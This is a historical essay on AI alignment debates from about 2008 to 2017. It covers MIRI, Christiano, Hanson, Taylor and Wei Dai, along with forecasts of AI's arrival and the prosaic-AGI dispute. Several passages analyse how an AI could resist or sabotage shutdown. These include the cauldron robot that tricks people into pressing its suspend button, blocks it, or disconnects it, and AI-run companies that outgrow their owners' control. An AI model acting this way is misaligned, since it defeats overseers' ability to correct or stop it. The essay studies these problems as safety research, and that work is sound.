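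How much warning an AI's builders would get depends on how fast it improves. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then quickly surpass people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from this "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built layer by layer in 1942. Each layer added little, but once each split atom led on average to slightly more than one other, the reaction sustained itself. By this analogy, if each improvement an AI makes leads to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, and if it leads to 1.0006, the process grows. Steady work by the builders could then lead to a sudden jump in the AI's abilities. Whether self-improvement in AI has such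 a threshold was a main point of dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

### Why MIRI wanted designs it could understand

If mistakes in an AI's goals may be invisible during development and impossible to correct afterwards, its builders have to know beforehand what their design will do. The logician Henry Rice proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication. Engineers still build chips that multiply reliably, because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will certainly hold 30 tons without being able to predict how much weight an arbitrary structure will hold.

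Yudkowsky put the early enthusiasm for neural networks at the other extreme. He compared researchers who had expected layered networks to become "intelligent" through training with alchemists, who could not say why a recipe should turn lead into gold and not gold into lead. He feared that people would one day build a powerful AI by accumulating algorithms that worked, much as natural selection had built the human mind, and would then believe it was friendly with as little justification. He added that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is safe enough if people realise that they don't know.

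In 2002 he had doubted that neural networks could lead to general intelligence. His objection to their opacity was separate and did not depend on their failing. When someone praised neural networks in 2008 for solving problems in ways that nobody understood, he complained that not understanding one's own AI is bad. An opaque method would worry him more if it worked.

Hibbard thought this demand for understanding did not fit with learning. He wrote to Yudkowsky that effective reinforcement learning depends on things like random mutation and inspired, crazy ideas. He did not see how anyone could reconcile that with a proof that a design would never break certain rules. Their quarrel over smiley faces came partly from different expectations about the kind of AI people would build. Hibbard expected a system that learns its values and gets better at recognising them as it grows more intelligent.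 Yudkowsky wanted builders to settle the values before the system grew powerful, without relying on labelled examples.

At the end of his chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that people must build AI "as the exact application of an exact art". He expected them to design new minds rather than enhance human brains, because he thought this would be easier, just as building a Boeing 747 from scratch would be easier than scaling up a bird. He wanted builders to understand the minds they made because he thought the alternative was deadly. That danger is a reason to hope for AI that its builders understand, but it is not evidence that this kind of AI will be built.

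### Dates that depend on ideas nobody has had

No theory of intelligence exact enough for this purpose existed, and it is hard to predict when someone will have an idea that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made this point in *How We’re Predicting AI* by separating "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that mainly needs money and effort, such as finishing a video game or shrinking transistors, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Insights are harder to predict. Mathematicians know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis states, but they seldom predict when someone will prove it. If AI needs insights, forecasters do not even know what the missing ideas are. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that people who predicted AI's arrival from the growth of computing power often did not consider whether it needed insights and treated it as pure grind.

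They also examined how people had forecast AI in the past. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. He and Sotala then sorted them into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and found the following:

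- Experts disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between their predictions were common.
- Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%).
- The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI showed a very similar pattern.
- People did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, 12 (22%) fell within five years of its end.

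Armstrong and Sotala called the preference for forecasts of 16 to 25 years weak evidence, and the samples are small. Armstrong also had to use his judgement to turn phrases such as "during this century" into years. A forecast is not wrong just because earlier people made the same one and failed. But research on expertise gives a further reason for doubt, because experts judge well when they get quick feedback, and people who forecast AI almost never get any.

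By this measure Yudkowsky's early forecasts were ordinary. In 1996 he predicted the Singularity for 2021, 25 years ahead, and in 1999 he predicted it for 2020, 21 years ahead. MIRI later used Armstrong and Sotala's result to warn that even AI experts probably could not predict AI well, and added that most surveys of those experts suffered from strong sampling bias. This was a large change from the group's earlier hope of testing an AI in 2007.

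Someone can be unsure when AI will arrive without expecting it late. Two people might both think AI as likely to arrive before 2060 as after it, but one might give it a 5% chance within fifteen years and the other 25%. The second has five times as much reason to prepare for an early arrival. This is why Yudkowsky wanted people to start work on Friendly AI. He thought it takes at least ten years to become outstanding in any field, so people had to start training long before anyone urgently needed them. He doubted that money could shorten the training. He expected that if a foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit and produce mostly false solutions.

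His pessimism was therefore partly about time. In 2006 he thought Friendly AI was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be beyond human ability.

### Agent foundations and the suspend button

MIRI responded by looking for the missing theory. By the middle of the 2010s its researchers called this work agent foundations, the study of idealised mathematical models of reasoning and decision, with the aim of making AI designs understandable and safe. They often asked how they would build an agent with some desirable property if they had unlimited computing power. With unlimited computing power, a perfect chess player is easy to describe, because it only has to check every possible game. If nobody can describe the desired agent even then, an idea is missing and faster computers will not help.

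In one example of this work, from the MIRI talk, the cauldron robot has a suspend button. People want the robot to fill the cauldron until someone presses the button, then shut down safely, and not to interfere with the button. The obvious rule gives the robot 1 point for a full cauldron if the button is off, and 1 point for being safely suspended if the button is on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects 0.90 points from filling the cauldron and 0.99 from suspending itself, because suspending is easier. It gains 0.09 points if somebody presses the button, so it does better by tricking people into pressing it or by pressing it itself. If the numbers were reversed, it would do better by stopping people from pressing it.

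The next attempt adds a correction, θ, to the score for being suspended:

θ = (best expected score from filling the cauldron) − (best expected score from being suspended).

Here the correction θ is 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09, so the robot expects 0.90 points whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore has no reason to influence that choice, but it also loses nothing by disconnecting the button. With the button disconnected, pressing it no longer makes the robot suspend itself, so the best score from being suspended falls from 0.99 to 0. The correction then rises to 0.90 − 0 = 0.90, and the total is still 0.90. The correction offsets the loss from any other damage to the shutdown mechanism in the same way. The robot behaves as if its only goal were to fill the cauldron, and it might build helpers that ignore the button.

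Another approach is to look for a policy that is best given how likely the policy itself makes a button press. Often no such policy exists. An amended version using Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect does have solutions, but they are odd. In 2016 Yudkowsky still called the suspend button an open problem.

MIRI made more progress on a formal version of the Gandhi case, in which an agent builds a successor. Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, and wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot work out all the successor's decisions in advance, or the successor would be no smarter. So it must prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this when both agents use the same formal system. If a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this system proves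 P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this for every P, because it would then prove every statement, including contradictions. An agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker formal system, but then each generation's system has to be weaker than the last.

Armstrong and Sotala had extracted a mild prediction of this kind from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who claimed that Gödel's theorems make AI impossible. They called his claim a very strong conclusion that depends on accepting many of his own judgements, and replaced it with the weaker, testable claim that the programmers of advanced AI will have to deal with the problem of self-reference.

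These results are mathematically sound, but it is less clear how much we can learn from them about alignment, because they concern agents with explicit utility functions or explicit proofs. The suspend-button problem is a useful warning for anyone who trains an AI to pursue a goal and expects to be able to switch it off. But a solution would be much harder to apply to a trained network, which may have no place where a programmer could write the corrected formula. MIRI's research was likely to be useful mainly if people built AI the way MIRI thought they should.

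### Hanson and Legg combine the answers differently

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, mainly about whether an AI would improve itself so quickly that it, or the small team behind it, could take over the world. MIRI published the posts in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Hanson thought that if a head start on self-improving tools were enough, this team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead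 it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He did accept that growth can speed up dramatically, and counted at most three cases in human history. His model of these transitions pointed to another one, which Armstrong and colleagues described as a revolution in AI or in "emulations", artificial copies of human brains. They questioned the model because the earlier transitions could easily have happened at other times. The industrial revolution, for example, might have come later if Europe had had little coal.

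Hanson's alternative, brain emulation, affects both the expected arrival date and the difficulty of alignment. Armstrong and Sotala considered it one of the few routes to AI for which someone had made a convincing case that only grind remained, so its arrival is easier to predict. A faithful copy of a person would also start out with that person's values, so nobody would have to write them down. People who expect emulations can therefore accept Yudkowsky's point about the complexity of values and still worry less.

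Hanson was also less alarmed because he did not expect one competitor to win everything. He thought the winners in farming and industry had been less dominant than the winners in earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked more easily between rivals. He saw this as a good sign. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's factors for how far a winner pulls ahead, but added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this factor explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also objected to Hanson's use of "friendliness" for the question of dominance, since an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still treat people well.

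Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed more than they seemed to about what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky had described it in 2002 as a system of many specialised parts, which is close to Hanson's thousands of insights. They disagreed about who would supply the parts. Yudkowsky thought a small team could build a primitive mind that would help to find the rest, while Hanson thought the rest would come from the whole economy. Hanson's evidence was about human teams, whose members' brains did not improve along with their tools, so it does not settle what an AI could do by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had no example of an AI that had done so. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he later proposed that each side state its assumptions as curves of return on investment, showing how much further improvement each gain in intelligence buys, so that historical evidence could count against them.

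Hanson's view of AI did not make alignment easier, except for emulations. Gradual change among many competitors makes a mistake less harmful, because others can respond to it. That lowers p(doom) but doesn't make it easier to specify what people value.

Legg combined these expectations differently. He had told Yudkowsky that powerful AGI would probably come before anyone could make it Friendly. If people can build AGI without the theory that would make it safe, the difficulty of that theory doesn't delay AGI, but makes it more likely that AGI arrives before the theory does. Legg could therefore share much of Yudkowsky's concern without thinking that one group's caution would change the outcome.

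### Which steps depend on the kind of AI

| Step in the argument | Does it depend on how people build the AI? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence does not determine goals | No, as a claim about what is possible. The goals an AI is likely to have do depend on the method. |
| Human values are complex | No. How easily an AI can pick them up does. |
| A strong search exploits a flawed goal | Partly. It applies to an AI that searches widely for the highest score. |
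| Goals must survive self-modification | Largely. It matters most for an AI that edits its own code. |
| There may be only one chance | Yes. It needs a sudden rise in abilities, or an AI that hides its aims. |

The steps of the argument that hold for any AI establish only that a dangerous AI is possible and that nobody can specify good behaviour in a sentence. Hanson and Legg could accept both claims. The case for expecting disaster relied on the other steps, and Yudkowsky had formed his view of those while thinking about seed AI. A network that engineers retrain from outside, for instance, does not have to prove anything about its own next version. The engineers instead have to check each new version and deal with any accidental changes to its goals.

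The case against opaque methods also depends on how much people can learn about a system by testing it. If its behaviour in development is a good guide to its behaviour later, builders can do without much of the theory. Yudkowsky denied that it was a good guide, for the reasons in *Magical Categories*, but his evidence was a calculation about possible concepts and an unsourced story.

He expected safe AI to need a deep theory of intelligence, and as long as AGI seemed to need the same theory, the two might arrive together. If some opaque method turned out to be enough, AGI would no longer have to wait for the theory, and people would be building the kind of system he thought hardest to make safe. Someone who accepted this argument and then saw such a method succeed would have reason both to expect AGI sooner and to think it would be harder to align.

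## 2016–2017: the argument that deep learning might suffice, and the dispute over it

By 2016 the opaque methods that Yudkowsky distrusted were working well. Deep networks could describe images in words, play a wide range of Atari games and beat a champion at Go. People who worried about advanced AI had to consider that it might develop from systems like these, without the theory of intelligence that MIRI was still looking for.

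In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should probably make this possibility their largest focus. He was then close to finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data. He later researched alignment at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). His 2016 argument covered the kind of AI, its date and the difficulty of aligning it, but he linked the date to the kind of AI much more closely than he linked either to the difficulty.

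### What prosaic AGI would leave unsolved

A prosaic AGI, in Christiano's sense, could reproduce human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would still learn which approach worked and, surprisingly, that it required no new idea. They would also have a real system to experiment on. Christiano thought this might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

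He expected a superhuman prosaic AGI to get its abilities from reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to go beyond human performance. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate. A program can easily calculate a game's score or a company's profit, but nobody knew how to write one that calculates how well an action fits what people want.

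He illustrated the danger with an automated company that learns to maximise its profit. It might make cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also influence government policy or extort money. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward, and the law could restrain it while it was weak. Once such companies were much more powerful than their owners and the police, neither the owners nor the law could restrain them. Christiano wrote that he felt pessimistic about human prospects in such a world.

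TurnTrout, a later commenter, objected that a reward changes the machine during training but is not a goal placed inside it, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a system can earn a high reward without trying to earn it, but he claimed that nobody knew how to choose rewards with the right effect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later proposed one approach, in which a model learns users' intentions from their feedback and an agent then trains on that model's scores. In 2016 Christiano considered all such proposals research projects of unpredictable length. He could write code that might become a superhuman learner if run on enough computers, but researchers working on alignment needed good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

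People could respond to the danger by agreeing not to let powerful systems act on their own. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might overtake the majority who kept it. Christiano compared this with the problem of nuclear weapons. He thought people would probably handle it, but that the risk was far too high to accept. The risk would be higher still if AI improved unusually fast, if political relations were tense, or if a large stock of computing power was already available to the first capable program. He was more optimistic about the overall outcome than about the technical problem, because he thought people might get by for a while with systems they had deliberately held back.

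### Why the work could start before the AI existed

According to the earlier *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, it is difficult or impossible to begin most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems before anyone has a working design for one. MIRI therefore chose questions that would arise with almost any advanced AI. Christiano replied, in effect, that if AGI was going to be prosaic, researchers already had something close to a working design, and alignment was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once AGI existed.

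Nobody knew the details, such as how the network's parts would fit together or which training tricks its builders would use, but Christiano thought most of them hardly mattered for the alignment proposals of the time. He also gave an upper limit on how much knowing them could help. Suppose, for illustration, that the right approach to alignment depends completely on which of several designs wins, and that the likeliest design has a one in four chance. If researchers work only on that design, there is a one in four chance that all their work will count. Knowing the winner in advance would therefore make them at most four times as productive.

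The limit holds only if the design that leads to AGI is already on the list, because researchers can't bet on an idea nobody has had. Christiano's case for starting at once therefore depended on AGI being prosaic, or at least similar enough to a prosaic system for the work to carry over. He thought even an AGI built on some new idea would probably use many of the same techniques and share the problems they cause.

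He put the probability of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, a modest figure given that he wanted it to be the field's largest focus. He saw no convincing argument against prosaic AGI, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power could do surprisingly well compared with programs that relied on understanding how to think. He believed that someone in 1990 who had to name a concrete way to build AGI could easily have given a probability of 10% to 20% to roughly the methods he had in mind. That is some evidence that people can anticipate a paradigm, but he made the estimate in 2016, knowing which methods had done well.

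He also argued that even if alignment turned out to be very easy, this was no reason to wait, because researchers should then be able to find a solution, or at least a candidate, quickly and move on to something else.

### How the date enters the argument

Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within ten to twenty years (2026 to 2036). Conversely, he thought that if powerful AI came soon, it was much more likely to be prosaic.

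Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within fifteen years as if it arrived later. He expected diminishing returns, since many other people would have worked on alignment by the time a later AI arrived. Under a simple model in which each doubling of the total work brings the same benefit, an extra hour is worth a tenth as much once the total is ten times as large. He offered the figure as a rough heuristic and did not derive it from data.

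Some invented numbers illustrate how much the weighting can matter. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within fifteen years, and is prosaic in 70% of those early cases but only 15% of later ones. Suppose also that an hour of work counts ten times as much in the early cases.

| Invented case | Probability | Importance of an hour's work | Probability × importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and prosaic | 0.14 | 10 | 1.40 |
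| Early, built on a new idea | 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Late and prosaic | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Late, built on a new idea | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.80 |

Prosaic AGI has a probability of 0.14 + 0.12 = 26%. Its share of the weighted importance is (1.40 + 0.12) / 2.80, or about 54%. Someone with these beliefs could think AGI will probably need a new idea and will probably take more than fifteen years, and still spend most of their time on prosaic AGI.

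Prosaic AGI's share depends on the weight given to early cases and on the link between date and paradigm. If early work were only three times as important, the share would be 39%. Even an enormous weight could not raise it above 70%, the proportion of early cases that are prosaic. If prosaic AGI were equally likely in early and late cases, its share would equal its probability, whatever the weight.

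The table contains no estimate of how hard alignment is, so two people could fill it in identically even if one expected deep learning to be fairly easy to align and the other expected it to be nearly impossible. Difficulty does matter, because an extra hour of work achieves nothing if the problem would solve itself or if nobody can solve it. But Christiano's reason for concentrating on early AI was that few people would have had time to work on it, which does not imply that early AI would be easier or harder to align than late AI.

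### Do early scenarios deserve the extra weight?

Christiano's factor of ten has drawn sympathetic criticism. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the group's note on the automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, agrees that early scenarios are more neglected. It adds that the value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in the probability of a takeover multiplied by the expected value of a future without one.

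Two members of the team estimated that second factor separately. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, leaders with bad values, and a society that fails to think its values through. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, one got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. They thought a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while by 2045 authoritarian governments would have more influence.

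On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well be able to achieve the larger reduction in the 2027 scenario, so it advises them to concentrate on the early end of a range from two to ten years. It advises donors to look towards the later end, because hiring people and starting projects takes time. For work on improving a future in which no takeover happens, it tentatively recommends focusing on scenarios more than ten years away.

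This challenges Christiano less than it seems to, because both 2027 and 2035 fall within fifteen years of the note, a period he had treated as one class. Only 2045 is late by his standard, and both sets of estimates put the value of that future below that of 2035 and no higher than that of 2027. For work against takeover, the note therefore supports giving more weight to AI arriving within about fifteen years, but not always giving the most weight to the earliest dates. The authors also warn that they might easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

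### MIRI's objection and the burden of proof

Christiano knew that MIRI's researchers had a more basic objection. They doubted that anyone could align a prosaic AGI, and thought the most promising route to safe AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first. They believed people would be in serious trouble if they built AGI without that understanding.

MIRI had set out this position that autumn in an appeal for donations. Nate Soares, who led the institute, wrote that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms more principled than the machine learning of the day. He thought that only a small share of all possible smarter-than-human systems could be aligned at all, and that an extra alignment researcher would be most useful in helping to ensure that the first general AI had one of these "alignable" designs. The wider research community, he thought,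 could then do much of the work of aligning it.

MIRI's view did not depend on a particular arrival date. In the same appeal, it said that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 or 150 years away. Soares did assume that people can use a capable system safely only if they have a good model of how it reasons and how its reasoning serves the intended goal. He acknowledged in a footnote that he had not argued for this assumption and planned to write more. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a later version of the objection, calling the prospects for alignment quite dim without some science of artificial minds.

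Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that a problem has no solution, because that claim covers every possible solution, just as the claim that a computer system is secure covers every possible attack. He thought no existing argument that prosaic alignment was infeasible was anywhere near rigorous enough to support such a claim.

He also thought MIRI's view, if true, was a reason to study prosaic alignment. Researchers who looked for a solution and failed might at least find out why the problem was so hard. A proof that prosaic alignment was infeasible would show that people could not quickly catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to rely on agreements to prevent a catastrophe. Such a proof was probably also the only thing that could persuade AI researchers to change their methods.

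This is a good reply to someone who claims that prosaic alignment is impossible, but a weaker one to someone who only thinks that researchers are unlikely to solve the problem in time. Someone can doubt that a solution will arrive by a certain date without ruling out every possible solution, and MIRI wrote in 2016 only that alignment would be much more difficult without a theory. Christiano also thought the existing approaches might take a long time. His argument shows that the work was worth trying even at low odds of success, but it doesn't estimate those odds.

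### The intuitions on each side

In January 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, tried to explain the disagreement by listing eighteen intuitions behind it. She described the question as whether to study "messy" AGI, which a training process finds by adjusting a system until it works, or "principled" AGI, which people design from a theory. The intuitions she attributed to MIRI were mainly those of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, and she checked them with Soares.

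Taylor thought both sides accepted the steps of Yudkowsky's argument that hold for almost any powerful agent, and agreed that patching one failure tends to produce another. Christiano accepted all this, so the dispute was about what a solution would look like.

On the MIRI side, Taylor listed the belief that people can often resolve a confusion by working out which mental procedure produces it. She expected mainstream AI research to be bad at this. For example, researchers who train a network to predict mathematical facts may get good predictions while their confusion about how anyone should reason about unproved mathematics remains, hidden in whatever the network has learned.

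With a principled design, people could explain why the AI does what it does. Taylor's example was minimax, a procedure for games in which a player assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply. Someone could have discovered it by observing their own thinking during a game, and a program that follows it chooses moves for reasons a person can recognise. MIRI hoped to find comparable procedures for intelligence in general. Without one, its researchers found it hard to imagine what would justify believing that an AI was aligned.

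Christiano drew his intuitions from technical research, where he thought nearly every problem either can be solved or can't be solved for a good reason, so researchers should propose solutions and look for the obstacle that defeats each one. For alignment, this meant taking whatever made an AI capable and trying to build an aligned system that worked for the same reason. If a network became competent because training adjusted it towards a measure of competence, researchers should look for a way to adjust it towards competence and alignment together. Building on what already makes AI capable matters because safety researchers are a small part of the field and can't expect to invent better AI than everyone else.

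He also thought that an AI could learn people's short-term preferences, including their wish to stay in control, without anyone first solving the deep questions about human values. And he hoped that a small amount of human supervision would be very effective. If people check only a small fraction of an AI's decisions, they can spend a day on each, even if the AI made it in a second. They can also get help from AI systems that are already trustworthy, and so supervise steadily more capable ones. Nobody had shown that this could work in practice, but Christiano had found no fundamental obstacle.

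One intuition on Christiano's list was that good reasoning may be as messy as biology, which has a few large principles and a huge amount of detail that nobody can reduce to simple rules. Taylor counted the success of deep learning as evidence that AI systems usually do best when they learn how to reason instead of following rules people write. If so, MIRI's theory might be very hard to find, and people would probably build the first AGI before finding it. Someone who accepts this and also shares MIRI's belief that only principled systems are safe has reason to be very pessimistic.

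Taylor found all eighteen intuitions at least somewhat compelling. She was still somewhat optimistic about turning arbitrary abilities into aligned ones, and pessimistic about the alternatives. But Christiano had objected that MIRI's doubts were about all possible solutions, and she pointed out that his own approach makes a similarly broad claim about all possible AI systems, since it needs a way to align whatever kind of AI turns out to be powerful. She added that it might be much easier to find one good AI system than to convert any given one.

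She also found that both sides agreed AI systems would need simple rules of reasoning that work on questions where nobody can check the answer, like those scientists use to make predictions about distant galaxies. Searching blindly for agents that reason well might produce capable agents with bad goals. Taylor thought this problem required agent foundations, and that Christiano's methods might then turn the resulting theory into a practical system that uses deep learning.

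### Wei Dai's greater pessimism

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing participant in these discussions, replied to Taylor that he was more pessimistic than either Christiano or MIRI. He thought they disagreed about two things and were both too hopeful about each.

One question was how much help people would need to work out what they really value, and how hard that help would be to provide. Dai thought people understood very little about how philosophy makes progress. Where nobody can check an idea with an experiment or a proof, people's opinions tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. Decades after researchers first proposed expected utility theory, they were still confused about how it applied to bargaining. He expected it to take decades to teach an AI to support human reflection properly, even after someone had found a promising approach.

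The other was whether an aligned AI could compete with an unaligned one. Christiano wanted to match unaligned systems built with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI, as Dai understood it, wanted to beat them. Dai expected aligned systems to be more complex, and so more expensive to design and maintain and harder to secure. An AI that has to keep consulting a human controller has a weak point that a paperclip maximiser lacks. Christiano hoped that if the project was doomed, researchers would find a fundamental reason why aligned AI was impossible. Dai did not expect them to find one. He was almost sure that efficient aligned systems could exist, but thought that, for many untidy reasons, they would take much more time and money to build.

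Taylor answered the point about philosophy with a thought experiment. An AI could put a group of people in a safe place, acquire as much power as possible without endangering them, and ask them after a hundred years what to do next. If they weren't ready, they could take another hundred.

Dai replied that such a group would be a tempting target, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Other AI systems might also merge into powerful coalitions, which an AI with such unusual aims might not be able to join on good terms.

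Christiano then joined the exchange to defend the idea. He argued that the AI would only have to understand what it means to protect people and give them real control over resources, not solve philosophical problems in general. He thought the people would be no harder to guard than the AI's own hardware. Dai disagreed because an AI, unlike people in a box, can copy itself, spread out and redesign its defences. On coalitions, Christiano suggested that two equally strong AI systems could build a joint successor and flip a coin later to decide which of them would direct it. Dai objected that an agent that values each doubling of resources equally should refuse this deal, because it would lose badly from a gamble between everything and nothing.

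Christiano and Dai did not resolve the argument. Christiano regarded failed bargains and unsolved philosophical questions as separate problems, like the invention of a destructive weapon, and thought they changed the value of alignment work by no more than about a factor of two. Dai thought an AI would have to handle such problems itself, and that nobody could foresee them all. They therefore disagreed partly about how much the word "alignment" covers. Dai's pessimism did not depend on AI arriving soon or being built with deep learning. It led him to recommend looking for other ways to reduce the danger, especially ones that did not need the same conditions to succeed.

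### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

MIRI started preparing for AGI that resembled deep learning some months before Christiano published his argument. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of the next year on a new project to study what would follow if fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks led to AGI. MIRI still took no position on when AI would match people or whether it would resemble existing systems, but recent progress suggested that such methods could be very powerful.

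Expectations about when AGI would arrive played a part in this change. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is the project's abbreviated name), Taylor recalls deciding around March 2016 that safety researchers should think more about machine learning. At about the same time, some other researchers came to expect AGI sooner. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which presented the finished agenda in July, described the work as most useful if advanced AI was fairly near and developed fairly directly from current techniques.

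In a talk later published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Taylor stated the project's assumptions. AGI would rely heavily on something like deep learning, it would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and it was a good idea to build AI that carries out limited tasks. She wasn't confident in any of these, but thought them about as plausible as the main alternatives. She added in her notes that someone could accept the project while expecting AGI to take much longer, because the early scenarios were more urgent. Like Christiano, she separated the date someone thinks likely from the date they should prepare for.

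A limited task might be to build a million houses or cure cancer. Taylor hoped that such an AI could remove the immediate dangers and give people more time to work on anything more ambitious. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight problems to solve first. The first three keep a person closely involved, and the others are about making an AI safer when it acts alone:

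- **Ambiguity:** get a system to notice when its training examples do not settle a case, and to ask.
- **Imitation:** get a system to copy a person's behaviour faithfully, including the parts that a checking program would miss.
- **Oversight:** get a system that writes a story, for example, to provide a report that helps a person judge it and notice plagiarism.
- **Goals in the world:** get a system to want a strawberry in the room, and not merely a camera image of one.
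- **Conservative concepts:** get a system that makes burritos from examples to avoid odd cases, such as tiny ones.
- **Low impact:** get a system to build a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials.
- **Mild optimisation:** get a system to stop once it has done a task well enough.
- **Instrumental incentives:** remove a system's reasons to resist shutdown or to gather resources it doesn't need.

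The ambiguity problem shows how the researchers hoped to proceed. The network in Yudkowsky's tank story had no way to tell whether its task was to recognise tanks or weather. Taylor's talk described an existing method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, that keeps every model that still fits the examples. Suppose the system is shown a picture of a tank in sunshine, and three such models put the probability that it shows a tank at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. These estimates differ by more than a set tolerance, so the system declines to answer and asks a person, whose label helps to eliminate the wrong models. If the estimates are within the tolerance, the system answers, and it fails if the answer is too far from the truth.

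Mathematicians can prove that this works with high probability and without too many questions, but only when the system has a small set of possible models or very simple ones, and one of the models is exactly right. Taylor noted that the real world is too complicated to fit inside any system's set of hypotheses. In a simple setting, the method answers Yudkowsky's worry about learning from examples, but it leaves open whether anything similar could work for a large network.

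### Was the agenda prosaic?

MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on this project, so outsiders sometimes concluded that it had come round to working on prosaic AGI. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on how much university research helps with AI safety, read the agenda this way. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied in a comment that he did not think any of MIRI's major programmes had been about prosaic alignment, and the essay's author added a note to it.

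Bensinger's reply distinguishes three claims: that people will be able to align an AGI built without new ideas, that AGI may come from descendants of current machine learning, and that working with machine learning helps researchers understand alignment in general. He thought the agenda assumed some mixture of the last two. It did not assume the first, because MIRI still expected to need deep new insights into intelligence before it could align anything.

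MIRI's announcement of the agenda supports him. In it, MIRI repeated that alignment would be much more difficult without a basic formal theory of reliable reasoning, and the institute kept the other half of its time for agent foundations. A comment replying to MIRI's appeal that autumn described the project as preparation for a pessimistic scenario, with little time before AGI and technology not much more principled than existing deep learning. So in 2016 MIRI and Christiano could prepare for the same early, deep-learning AGI while disagreeing about how hard it would be to align. Christiano thought nobody had good grounds for confidence that aligning it was infeasible, while MIRI regarded the scenario as a bad situation that people might have to make the best of.

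In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI (2016) expected modest progress and said it was hard to tell whether there would be breakthroughs. Taylor later reported slow progress. She had developed some ideas about ambiguity, then decided they were probably a dead end. Although she officially led the project, she had mostly worked on other things, including the theory of reasoning about unproved mathematics and the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

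Taylor explained that she had picked problems because they were important and might be solvable, without a strong sense of how to solve them. Researchers in agent foundations usually had a clear idea of what a mathematical solution would look like, but she was not sure that anyone could even state the problem of goals in the world as mathematics. She came to think that the central problems of AI safety were philosophically hard, and so formalising people's current ideas would fail because those ideas were confused. This moved her closer to Dai's view of the difficulty, though she still thought it useful to ask how people could use machine-learning systems safely.

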